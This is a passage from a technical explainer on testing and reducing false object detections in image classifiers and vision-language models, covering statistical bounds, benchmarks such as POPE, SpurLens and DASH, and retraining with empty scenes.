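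Two people should then check every image at full size, also without seeing the model's answers. If they missed a bird only a few pixels wide, a correct detection would be counted as an error. Neuhaus and colleagues gave their checkers a third option for unsuitable images. A developer can add a similar option for doubtful cases, but should report how many there were, since discarding them makes the test easier.

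The definition of a false detection should match how the model will be used. If users receive an alert whenever the probability of a bird exceeds 80%, the test should use the same cutoff. The results should go in a table with one row per scene, like this invented example for a bird classifier.

| Scene without a bird | Images | False detections | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder | 300 | 120 | 40% | 45% |
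| Street | 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Beach | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Kitchen | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| All | 930 | 123 | 13% | |

The overall rate of 13% doesn't match the rate for any one type of scene, and it would change if the developer had collected more images of kitchens and fewer of feeders. A user who points a camera at a feeder needs to know the 40% rate for feeder scenes.

The developer can test whether the feeder is responsible by photographing the same gardens with the feeder taken down. If the rate of false "bird" answers falls from 40% to 2%, the feeder is the cue, but if the rate hardly changes, the model is responding to something else in the gardens. The developer also needs pictures of the same scenes with birds, because a model that never answered "bird" would have a perfect score in this table. *SpurLens* (2025) applies a similar test to models that answer questions about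 pictures.

### How many images are enough

A result of zero false detections doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for side effects that nobody in a small medical trial experienced. For 300 images, the bound is 0.99%. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 images with no false detections. The four empty feeders in the audit example would give a bound of 53%, even if the model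 got all of them right.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups in drug trials, such as age groups. Scenes are subgroups of the test images, so each needs its own bound. In the table, the beach and the kitchen both have no false detections, but the kitchen's bound is nearly ten times as high. Testing more scenes also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. With ten scenes, each with a separate 95% bound, the probability that all ten are correct can be as low as 60%. Using 5.3/n instead of 3/n raises that probability to about 95%, but a 1% bound then requires 530 clean images per scene instead of 300.

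All these figures assume independent images, but consecutive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical. Suppose 300 clean images consist of 30 frames from each of ten feeders. If the model always gives the same answer for the same feeder, the developer has effectively tested ten images, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. To lower the bound, the developer would need to photograph more feeders rather than take more frames of the same ten.

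## Testing vision-language models for absent objects

An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels even for a photograph of an empty bird feeder, but a vision-language model can answer that there is no bird. This removes one cause of false detections but adds another, since the answer now also depends on how the question is worded. A good test has to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the picture.

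### Captions and yes-or-no questions

CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts absent objects in captions. A program finds the object names in each caption, compares them with the picture's labels and calculates two figures:

share of mentions = mentions of absent objects / mentions of all objects

share of captions = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

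Suppose a model writes ten captions that mention five objects each, and four of the captions each include one absent object. Then 4 of the 50 mentions are wrong (8%), and 4 of the 10 captions contain an error (40%). The share of captions with an error tends to rise with caption length, since each additional object is another chance to make a mistake.

A caption can also mention an object without implying that it is in the picture. "A feeder with no birds" is correct if the feeder is empty, and "a man waiting for a bus" can be correct when no bus is visible. A program that only matches words could count both as false detections, so someone should read a sample of the captions it marks as wrong.

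POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues released in 2023, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" For questions about absent objects, it picks random COCO objects, objects that appear in many COCO pictures, or objects that often co-occur with those in view. For a picture of a laid table with no forks, these might be a zebra, a car and a fork. If a model wrongly reports forks more often than zebras, co-occurrence is a plausible reason, but if it also wrongly reports cars more often than zebras, it may simply favour common objects.

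POPE has become so easy that it no longer separates good models. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports true negative rates of about 96% on it. The true negative rate is the share of images without the target object for which a model correctly answers no, so it equals 100% minus the hallucination rate.

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in COCO. PaliGemma answered yes to 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. Augustin and colleagues checked all 137 pictures, found the object in 35 and could not decide about 31. Counting only the other 71 as false detections lowers PaliGemma's hallucination rate from 3.0% to 1.6%. This correction is larger than many differences between models. The team did not check the pictures for which PaliGemma answered no, so POPE may contain more label errors.

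### The effect of a single cue

To find out whether feeders make a model report absent birds, a tester needs pictures without birds, some with a feeder and some without. *SpurLens* defines the two measures as follows:

hallucination rate = "yes" answers / answers about target-absent images

hallucination gap = rate with the cue in view − rate without it

An overall hallucination rate can hide a large gap because it is a weighted average. If *s* is the share of target-absent images that show the cue, then

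overall rate = *s* × rate with the cue + (1 − *s*) × rate without it

Suppose 2% of the images show the cue, and a model's rates are 11.2% with the cue and 1.4% without it. The overall rate is then 1.6%, close to the rate without the cue.

*SpurLens* simplifies the formula by treating the rate without the cue as zero, which assumes that every false detection comes from images with the cue. This approximation is poor here, because 86% of the false detections in this example come from images without the cue. A cue can make a model unreliable on images that contain it without accounting for most of the model's errors.

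### How SpurLens looks for cues

The *SpurLens* procedure first uses a language model, GPT-4, to suggest 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target object. GPT-4 then answers questions about each suggestion, such as whether it is part of the target object and can exist without it. This removes parts such as a laptop's screen, and things without clear edges, such as sunlight.

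Next, OWLv2, a detector that searches for any object a user names, scores each picture for each cue. The score is its highest confidence that the cue is somewhere in the picture. The researchers sort the pictures by score and treat the top pictures as showing the cue and the bottom ones as lacking it. They usually take 100 from each end for COCO and 50 for ImageNet.

The model under test answers three versions of the yes-or-no question about each picture. The researchers calculate the gap for each cue, keep the cue with the largest gap for each object, and average the results over all objects.

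The detector could have biases of its own, such as reporting a feeder whenever it detects a bird. The researchers therefore asked people to check a sample of the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures for the cue. These people agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO pictures and 90% of the ImageNet pictures.

For COCO, the target-absent images come from the same broad group as the target object, such as animals or kitchen objects. The researchers left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often fails to label them. For ImageNet, they used the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet and took target-absent images from other classes. The table gives the average hallucination rates.

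| Model | COCO, no cue | COCO, cue in view | ImageNet, no cue | ImageNet, cue in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3.8% | 18.1% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.7% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 11.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The rate on COCO rises from 1.4% to 11.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.3% to 6.8% for Qwen3.5, the newest model in the table (2026). The Qwen3.5 row may contain a mistake. According to the text of *SpurLens*, the rate on ImageNet is at least 18 times higher with the cue, but this row gives a factor of only ten. Qwen3.5's gaps for individual COCO objects also average about 16 points, much more than the row's COCO gap of 6.5 points. Both discrepancies would disappear if the row's COCO and ImageNet figures were swapped. Either way, Qwen3.5 has a gap of at least 6.5 points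 on both datasets.

The same tendency appears when nobody asks about the object. When the researchers told Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent target object in 1.4% of the pictures without the cue and 8.8% of those with it. Its CHAIR score for captions rose from 39.7% to 45.8%. A habit of answering yes cannot explain this result, because the instruction named no object.

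Models also miss more objects when the usual cue is absent. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects in COCO pictures with the strongest cue but only 67.6% in pictures without it. GPT-5 recognised a gymnast's horizontal bar 22.7 percentage points more often when a foam pit was in view. Part of the difference may arise because the objects are smaller or partly hidden in the pictures without the cue, as with the vultures in trees.

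### Hills, mustard and vases

The averages combine very different objects. This table shows the strongest cue for several of them, with the hallucination gap in percentage points.

| Absent object | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3.5 | LLaVA-v1.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | Hill, 6.0 | Dog, 9.0 | Shepherd, 6.3 | Hill, 5.3 |
| Bird | Pond, 3.0 | Building, 4.3 | Feeder, 18.3 | Bush, 4.0 |
| Bear | Rock, 0.0 | Log, 0.0 | River, 1.3 | Log, 0.0 |
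| Sandwich | Mustard, 31.3 | Basket, 25.7 | Mustard, 66.7 | Mustard, 40.7 |
| Potted plant | Vase, 51.7 | Book, 36.3 | Vase, 83.0 | Vase, 36.7 |

False reports of sheep were more common in images with hills, much as Azure's tagger labelled empty green hillsides "sheep" in 2018. But here each image without sheep contained some other animal, because these images came from COCO's animal group. Animals on hills are often far away, so a model that mistook distant cows for sheep would produce the same gap. The result may therefore reflect poor perception as much as a learned link between hills and sheep.

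Some of the largest gaps may come from disagreements about what words cover. Pictures of food with mustard often show hot dogs, which some people would call sandwiches, and a vase of flowers is close to a potted plant. Animal categories have clearer boundaries and smaller gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap averages about 4 points for the ten animals, compared with 9.8 for all the COCO objects.

### How much the choice of the strongest cue adds

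Keeping only the cue with the largest gap inflates the result. Even if no cue had any effect, some gaps would be positive by chance, and the procedure would pick the largest.

*SpurLens* measured this inflation by replacing the detector's rankings with random ones. For each object, it took the largest gap from 16 random rankings and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. The test covered only the recognition of objects that were present. On COCO, the random rankings produced gaps of 8.4 to 10.6 points for four models, more than half as large as the gaps of 14.8 to 20.4 points for the real cues.

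The hallucination gaps have no such baseline, but a simple calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose a model makes false detections in 3% of pictures whatever they show. With 100 pictures at each end of a ranking, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

If 16 independent differences of this kind arose only by chance, the largest would average about 1.8 standard deviations, or roughly 4 points. Chance could therefore account for much of a 6.5-point gap, but only a small part of LLaVA-v1.6's 19.2-point gap on COCO.

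Another experiment avoids the problem because it doesn't select a cue for each model. For each COCO object, the researchers compared random images that lacked the object but came from its group with random images from other groups. They also compared Spurious ImageNet photographs, which show a cue without its object, with random ImageNet pictures.

| Model | COCO, other groups | COCO, same group | Random ImageNet | Spurious ImageNet |
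|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3.1% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 2.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

This is the strongest evidence in *SpurLens* that related scenes cause more false detections, because the difference appears for every model without a search for the worst cue. The gaps are smaller, however, at 2.1 points instead of 9.8 for GPT-4o-mini on COCO. They probably understate the effect of a strong cue, because many pictures from the same group do not contain one.

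These models made false detections on Spurious ImageNet much less often than ImageNet classifiers did. The classifiers made them in at least 33% of the photographs for each of the six classes described earlier. Being able to answer no probably helps the vision-language models. The comparison also favours them because the dataset includes only photographs that had fooled classifiers.

### Removing the object or its companion

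Comparing different photographs does not show whether the cue or something else in the scene misled the model. The *SpurLens* researchers therefore removed the target object from COCO pictures and asked the model about it again. A vision-language model's vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns them into numbers for the language model. Before the encoder processed the patches, the researchers deleted every one that overlapped the object.

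| Model | Object removed, no cue | Object removed, cue in view | Black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.1% | 35.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.1% | 34.8% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.4% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

These rates are much higher than for ordinary target-absent images. The researchers think pictures with missing patches are unfamiliar to the models and therefore harder. The scenes also suit the object unusually well, because it was in the original photograph. Its shadow may remain, and the positions of the missing patches might reveal its outline. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with one picture of a howler monkey, it mentioned a black silhouette but not the deleted patches, which is reassuring but only one example.

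Two of the models reported objects in a completely black picture 4.0% and 5.5% of the time. No visual cue can explain those answers, but the rates are well below those for pictures with a visible cue, so a general tendency to answer yes accounts for at most a small part of the problem in this test.

A test with Waterbirds changes the background instead. The researchers gave the models a list of waterbird species and asked whether each picture contained a waterbird. Qwen2-VL wrongly answered yes for 36% of land birds pasted onto water and 4% of those on land. The rates were 23% and 0.2% for LLaVA, and 61% and 29% for Llama. The birds are cut-outs, so their natural surroundings cannot explain the difference. The question also requires knowledge of bird species, so these rates are weak evidence about simpler questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird.

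Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, replaced a companion object and left the rest of the scene unchanged. They started with 757 COCO pictures and counts of how often COCO's objects appear together. In each picture, they chose one object to replace and another to keep. A language model then picked a replacement that rarely appears with the kept object, and an image generator painted it in. For example, a picture of a person on skis can become one of a bear on skis. After removing poor edits by hand, they had 1,387 altered pictures.

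They asked the same questions before and after the edit, about absent objects that often appear with the original object. For example, if a person in the image had led a model to report an absent backpack, replacing the person should reduce that error. Poor visual recognition, a tendency to answer yes, or a backpack missing from COCO's labels should affect both versions about equally. The difference between the two hallucination rates is therefore a better estimate of the original object's influence than either rate alone.

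| Model | Original pictures | Companion replaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.2 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 1.1 points |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 2.8 points |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 7.1 points |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 10.2 points |

Replacing one companion removed about 40% of Kimi-VL's false detections but about 6% of LLaVA-NeXT's, so most of LLaVA-NeXT's errors must have other causes. Co-occurrence could still be one of them, because the ski slope and the skis remain in view.

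Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may depend more on co-occurrence. LLaVA-OneVision is an exception in this table, since it is newer than LLaVA-NeXT but has the smallest difference. It was also less likely to report objects that were present, recognising 82.8% of those that stayed in the original pictures, while the other four models recognised 88.9% to 91.0%.

After the edits, the models also recognised the unchanged objects, such as the skis, 2.8 to 5.4 points less often. This may be because an object that usually appears with them was gone, but it may also be because the image generator can damage nearby objects.

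### Searching the web for unexpected cues

All these tests start from cues that somebody thought of or from COCO's 80 categories. Augustin and colleagues instead searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that make a particular model report an absent object. They did this for 380 objects and three models: PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one using the language model Vicuna and the other using Mistral.

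In one version of the search, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it, such as a bird feeder in a lush garden for "hummingbird". A search program retrieves 20 web images for each description. OWLv2 then discards any image if it has even slight confidence that the object is present. The search keeps the remaining images for which the model under test answers yes.

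The second version can find cues that no description mentions. It begins with the same 50 descriptions, but an image generator turns each one into a picture and then adjusts it in small steps. Each step aims to reduce

loss = −ln(probability of "yes") − ln(1 − detector's confidence in the object)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a garden and the detector finds no hummingbird in it, the loss is 0.36. Adding a hummingbird might raise the probability to 0.99, but if the detector's confidence rose to 0.9, the loss would be 2.31. Minimising the loss therefore favours pictures that fool the model without showing the object. The generated pictures are used only to search for similar real ones.

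In both versions, the search then looks for up to 50 neighbours of each successful image, removes near-duplicates and keeps the remaining images that also fool the model. This distinguishes a repeated weakness from an isolated mistake. Finally, it clusters similar images.

The searches found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine three models and two search methods, so the same kind of scene can count several times. For PaliGemma, the search using generated pictures found an average of 10.3 clusters per object, compared with 5.0 using descriptions alone.

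Many clusters show familiar cues, such as water cannons for "fireboat" and mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a mountain bird. In stranger clusters, PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, sausages in pictures of baobab trees and apples in pictures of colourful rubber boots. LLaVA-NeXT reported beehives in portraits of women. Augustin and colleagues suggest that it had confused beehives with the hairstyle of the same name, and that the mountainside error may come partly from places called Ptarmigan Peak. An audit that counts objects in photographs would not find associations that come from shared names.

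To check that the objects were really absent, the researchers examined ten of PaliGemma's images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them and uncertain in another 7.8%. Most of these failures came from a few objects that the detector handled badly. For example, it did not count vans and trucks as cars.

### Results on DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues built a smaller test, called DASH-B, from these images. It covers 70 objects and has 1,341 images in which two people confirmed that the object was absent, plus a similar number that contain the object. The table compares true negative rates on POPE and DASH-B.

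| Model | POPE, correct "no" | DASH-B, correct "no" | DASH-B, correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 97.3% | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 77.0% | 95.7% |

PaliGemma 2 is the best of the four models at answering no on POPE and the worst on DASH-B, while GPT-4o-mini is the worst on POPE and the best on DASH-B. However, GPT-4o-mini's POPE figure covers only the 77.5% of pictures for which it gave a valid answer.

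DASH-B, like Spurious ImageNet, tests known weaknesses. An image could enter the set only if it had already fooled two other strong models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2. The low rates on DASH-B therefore do not show how often the tested models fail in ordinary use.

Larger models did not always do better. In the InternVL2.5 family, the share of correct "no" answers rose from 47.2% at 8 billion parameters to 57.3% at 26 billion, then fell to 50.3% at 78 billion.

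Accuracy alone can disguise a model that almost always answers yes. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna was right about 96.9% of the objects that were present but only 10.4% of those that were absent. Its overall accuracy was 53.7%, which sounds like guessing. The harmonic mean shows the imbalance more clearly:

2 × 0.969 × 0.104 / (0.969 + 0.104) = 0.19

The researchers used this model to find the images, so its score is unfairly low. The harmonic mean is still useful for other models, because one that always answers yes gets a harmonic mean of zero despite an accuracy of 50%.

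### Whether models hallucinate rare objects more

Augustin and colleagues also compared four groups of 25 objects, ranging from the most common in OpenImages to the rarest, some of which had no examples there. For all three models, the search found more misleading images for rare objects than for common ones. For PaliGemma, it found an average of 506 per object in the rarest group.

This suggests that seeing more examples of an object makes a model less likely to report it falsely. The result is weaker evidence about what the training data contained, because nobody counted the objects in all the data the models learned from. OWLv2 may also miss rare objects more often, in which case some of these images contain them. A model may not know what a rare object looks like, and guess from its name or from where it would usually be found. Co-occurrence could produce many of the same errors.

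### How the wording changes the answer

To test how much the wording of the question matters, Augustin and colleagues tried 11 versions on the images in which each model had wrongly reported an object. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna answered yes 82% of the time on average, and the Mistral version 79%, with only moderate variation between wordings. PaliGemma's answers depended more on the wording. It answered yes to about 87% of the questions that began "Can a ... be seen", but to only 31% of those that asked "Is ... in the image?"

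PaliGemma had learned from many questions worded almost like the second one, and the benefit did not carry over to other wordings. Since the pictures were the same, the difference must come from how the model handles language. The second wording might also make PaliGemma miss visible objects more often, but the researchers did not test this for each wording.

A question can also mislead a model by assuming that the absent object is there, like the ReactBench question about the wheels of a skateboard that has none. The model may answer wrongly because it sees a skateboard, because it accepts the questioner's assumption, or both. Asking whether the skateboard has wheels is a better test of what the model detects, but the loaded question is closer to what a mistaken user might ask.

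*SpurLens* tested whether better wording could reduce false detections. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the hallucination rate on Spurious ImageNet. The second covers 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues, and is the share of objects the model recognised in pictures without the usual cue.

| Method | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% / 91.9% | 11.0% / 84.7% | 12.5% / 85.2% |
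| Majority vote over three wordings | 8.6% / 92.4% | 7.5% / 87.0% | 11.0% / 86.4% |
| Describe the picture, then answer | 4.0% / 82.3% | 7.6% / 84.4% | 5.6% / 72.0% |
| Look for details and beware of backgrounds | 16.4% / 89.3% | 15.1% / 87.0% | 24.6% / 91.2% |
| The same, with a list of possible cues | 5.5% / 85.9% | 4.8% / 63.2% | 11.1% / 81.2% |
| Warning about the strongest cue | 4.8% / 88.9% | 10.3% / 85.6% | 9.5% / 82.7% |

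The general warning about misleading backgrounds increased false detections in all three models. It included an instruction to look for details that would confirm the object, which may have made false detections more likely. Asking for a description first more than halved the hallucination rate for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, but both then missed more real objects. A majority vote reduced hallucinations less but did not increase the number of missed objects.

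According to *SpurLens*, none of the methods is significantly better than the plain question. That seems too dismissive of a drop from 9.5% to 4.0%, which could matter to a user who can tolerate missed objects. But with every method, models still hallucinated more often when the cue was present than when it was absent. The test also unfairly favored the warning about the strongest cue, because the researchers had used the same pictures to identify that cue.

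### Image data or language training

A vision-language model's vision encoder and language model both affect how often it reports absent objects. Augustin and colleagues showed other models the images that had fooled PaliGemma. They compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that have different language models but share a vision encoder and training procedure. They also compared two versions of Prismatic that have different vision encoders but share a language model. The table gives the results for images from the text-based search.

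| Model | Part that differs | Absent objects reported | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Vicuna language model | 49% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Mistral language model | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Llama language model | 26% | 81% |
| Prismatic | CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic | SigLIP encoder | 44% | 77% |

Swapping the language model changed the hallucination rate by up to 23 points, and swapping the encoder changed it by 16. In both comparisons, the version with fewer false detections also recognised fewer real objects, so some of the difference comes from a general tendency to answer yes. The size of the language model had much less effect, since the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL reported absent objects at nearly the same rate.

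*SpurLens* also tested the vision encoder alone. For each of 15 objects, it trained a simple yes-or-no classifier on the Qwen2-VL encoder's outputs, averaged across all the patches in a picture. Without the usual cue, the classifiers recognised objects about 8 percentage points less often, compared with about 6 points for the full model. This test measured only missed objects, not false detections, and the classifiers could have learned the association from their own training pictures. The sizes of the gaps for individual objects were also only weakly correlated between the classifiers and the full model (0.25). The results suggest that the encoder probably contributes to the problem, but they don't rule out a contribution from the language model.

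Identifying which part of the model caused the error would not show which training data was responsible. A CLIP encoder learns from captions as well as pictures, and the language model learns from text before it learns from pictures. A model could associate feeders with birds because they appeared together in photographs, because captions mentioned both, or because its training text described feeding birds. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of pictures and text, which none of these tests did.

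The replacement test by Xu and colleagues connects false detections to image data most directly, because they chose the objects by counting which ones appear together in COCO. Replacing the companion object lowered the hallucination rate by 0.2 to 10.2 points, to between 5.0% and 20.5%. Even that reduction may not come from photographs, since people also mention these objects together in text. PaliGemma's drop from 87% to 31% was larger, but only the question changed, not the pictures.

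## Changing the training images

Once tests have shown which scenes mislead a model, the most direct remedy is to change its training images. A developer can add pictures of scenes that photographers left out, such as empty fields, or edit existing pictures to separate the object from its usual surroundings.

### How many empty fields to add

The pasture dataset has 90 pictures of fields with sheep and 10 of fields without. Adding 80 pictures of empty fields would make the split even, and adding 800 instead would match how often sheep appear in real fields.

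| Empty fields added | With sheep | Without sheep | Share with sheep | Sheep pictures in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 80 | 90 | 90 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 800 | 90 | 810 | 0.1 | 3 |

With an even split, the rule "grass means sheep" is right only half the time on field pictures, so a model can't do well on them without learning something else. Collecting 80 pictures is also much easier than collecting 800, and the developer doesn't need to know how common sheep really are. But the model's probabilities will be too high wherever sheep are rare. The pale blur from the first example, which is three times as common without sheep as with them, would get a probability of 25%, though the true figure is below 4%. A developer who knows the true odds can correct this by dividing the model's odds by the new selection ratio, which is 9.

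Matching the real proportion of fields with sheep gives the right probabilities without that correction, provided that people use the model in similar fields. But it also creates a new shortcut, because answering "no sheep" for every field is right 90% of the time. Sheep also become scarce during training, since a typical batch of 32 field pictures would have only three with sheep. An even split is therefore the safer starting point. The developer can then add empty fields in steps, and stop when the extra missed sheep outweigh the drop in false detections.

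Neither target makes grass irrelevant. If the collection also has 9,900 pictures of other places, none with sheep, an even split among the fields means that 50% of field pictures contain sheep, compared with about 1% of the whole collection. The new pictures have to show fields, because adding 80 pictures of empty kitchens would leave sheep in 90% of the field pictures.

### Why detectors need whole empty scenes

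A detector checks thousands of positions in each picture, and most of them contain no object. One photograph of a sheep in a field therefore already supplies many examples of plain grass, so adding photographs of empty fields might seem unnecessary.

But a detector also uses the surroundings of each position. If every field in the training set has a sheep in it, every example of plain grass comes from a picture that also contains a sheep. The detector never trains on a field where the correct output is no boxes, so it may learn that fields always contain sheep and, in an empty one, put a box on the rock that looks most like a sheep.

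Whole empty scenes can also show things that pictures with objects lack, such as unusual reflections or lookalikes. Lookalikes misled the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested, even though COCO's pictures contain many empty regions.

### Empty pictures of a river

Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, measured how the share of empty pictures affects a detector. They placed two cameras on the banks of a small river near Strasbourg. On 4 March 2025 they put bottles, plastic bags, polystyrene and wood into the water upstream. Kayaks also passed, and the cameras took 6,013 pictures. The empty pictures were 14,030 frames that the same cameras had taken on a cloudy day and a sunny day in February.

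With a fixed camera, a random split puts near-copies of the same scene in both the training set and the test set. To prevent this data leakage, the researchers grouped the debris pictures into 53 clusters by appearance, time and labelled objects, and put each cluster entirely in one set. They then trained two detectors, the small YOLOv8-n and the larger YOLOv11-m, with empty pictures making up 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data.

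Both did best at 20%. In the table, precision is the share of detections that are correct, and mAP@50 is the average precision across classes, counting a box as correct only if it overlaps the labelled box by at least 50%.

| Detector | Empty pictures | Precision | False detections per correct one | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n | 0% | 0.551 | 0.81 | 0.488 |
| YOLOv8-n | 20% | 0.704 | 0.42 | 0.618 |
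| YOLOv11-m | 0% | 0.491 | 1.04 | 0.536 |
| YOLOv11-m | 20% | 0.704 | 0.42 | 0.648 |

The number of false detections per correct one, which follows from the precision, fell by about half for YOLOv8-n and by more for YOLOv11-m. Total false detections were also lowest at 20%, with about 340 for YOLOv8-n and 360 for YOLOv11-m.

Once empty pictures exceeded 20% of the training data, both detectors found a smaller share of the real objects, and their mAP@50 fell steadily. Grimmer and colleagues attribute this to dilution. With a larger share of empty pictures, the detector gets fewer examples of debris and reports fewer objects, but its precision doesn't improve enough to make up for the ones it misses. The best share of empty pictures is far below half, perhaps because pictures with debris already contain a lot of empty water.

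Leakage could have hidden the benefit of adding empty pictures. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers split the pictures at random, which left near-copies of the test pictures in the training set. The detector, YOLOv11-m, had almost no room to improve, and adding 30% empty pictures lowered its mAP@50 from 0.976 to 0.959.

The 20% figure may not apply elsewhere, or even to another split of the same data. The researchers trained one model per setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Without leakage or empty pictures, YOLOv8-n scored 0.633 in the earlier version and 0.488 in the later one, a larger difference than the 0.130 gain from adding empty pictures. The two detectors gained similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both used the same data.

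Empty pictures were also added to the test sets, but they can only add false detections, so they do not explain the rise in precision. The dates are a bigger concern, because all the debris pictures come from one day in March and all the added empty ones from two days in February. A detector could learn to report less debris in February's light, which would improve its test results. Empty pictures taken on 4 March, between batches of debris, would have been a better test.

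### When the new pictures bring a new cue

The problem is worse if the empty pictures come from a different camera. Suppose the 100 original field pictures come from phones and the developer adds 800 webcam pictures of empty fields. The share of field pictures with sheep falls to 0.1, as intended, but among the phone pictures it is still 0.9, because 90 of the 100 show sheep. If the model can recognise webcam pictures by their blur, their colours or a date printed in the corner, it can learn to answer "no sheep" for those and keep reporting sheep in every phone picture of a field.

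To avoid this, the developer should collect pictures both with and without the object from each camera, place and season. The developer can check for leftover differences by training a small classifier to tell the new empty pictures from the old ones. If the classifier does this easily, the main model probably can too. A more direct check is to measure the main model's false detection rate on empty phone pictures kept out of training.

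### Teaching a vision-language model to answer no

Augustin and colleagues added web images without the target object to PaliGemma's training, choosing ones that their DASH search had found to mislead the model. For each object, they used 200 of these images, with "no" as the correct answer, and 400 images that contained the object. They excluded DASH-B images from this training set. They trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA, and made five passes through the data.

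| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-B, accuracy | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| DASH-B, correct "no" | 26.4% | 45.9% |
| DASH-B, correct "yes" | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| POPE, accuracy | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Captioning, average score on two datasets | 101.0 | 99.2 |
| Question answering, average accuracy on two datasets | 70.4% | 69.5% |

The gain on DASH-B is large, but the retrained model still reported the target object in 54% of the images that lacked it. The model also got slightly worse at captioning and question answering, which is unsurprising because the new training consisted only of yes-or-no questions about objects. Augustin and colleagues suggest mixing the images into a model's wider training instead of using them alone.

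The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines. Elsewhere it reports that the original PaliGemma recognised 97.7% of the objects present in DASH-B, which would make its accuracy 62.0%. The gain would then be 6.0 points instead of 11.6, and the training would have made the model miss more objects. With either baseline, correct "no" answers rise from 26.4% to 45.9%.

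Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers chose the images. PaliGemma was one of the models they used to find the DASH-B images, so the set includes many images that PaliGemma already got wrong, and almost any change to the model would correct some of those errors. Accuracy rose less on two tests that did not come from this search, from 93.2% to 95.4% on AMBER's questions about whether objects are present and from 79.9% to 80.2% on R-Bench.

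The choice of images that contain the object also matters. In an earlier run, the researchers collected all of these images from the web, where the object was usually prominent. After training, the model correctly answered "no" on 77.7% of the misleading images from clusters it had not trained on. It had wrongly answered "yes" on all of them before. But the share of objects it recognised in Objects365, a dataset in which many objects are small, fell from 69.0% to 56.6%, probably because every "yes" image in training had shown a large object. The researchers then repeated the run with images of these objects from Objects365's own training set. Recognition rose to 73.0%, above its original level, but the share of correct "no" answers on the unfamiliar clusters was only 57.6%.

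### Hidden objects in "empty" pictures

An image labeled as lacking an object may still contain it, and training on that image teaches the model to miss the object. About 5% of the DASH images that people checked contained the object, so for the training set Augustin and colleagues kept an image only if two stronger models also found no object. This removes many images with hidden objects, but it also discards the scenes that mislead all three models, which may be the most useful.

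The damage grows with the number of pictures added. Suppose 5% of the supposedly empty fields have a distant sheep that nobody noticed. Adding 80 fields would introduce four mislabelled sheep pictures alongside the 90 correct ones. Adding 800 would introduce 40, so almost a third of the sheep pictures would be mislabelled. This is another reason to start with an even split.

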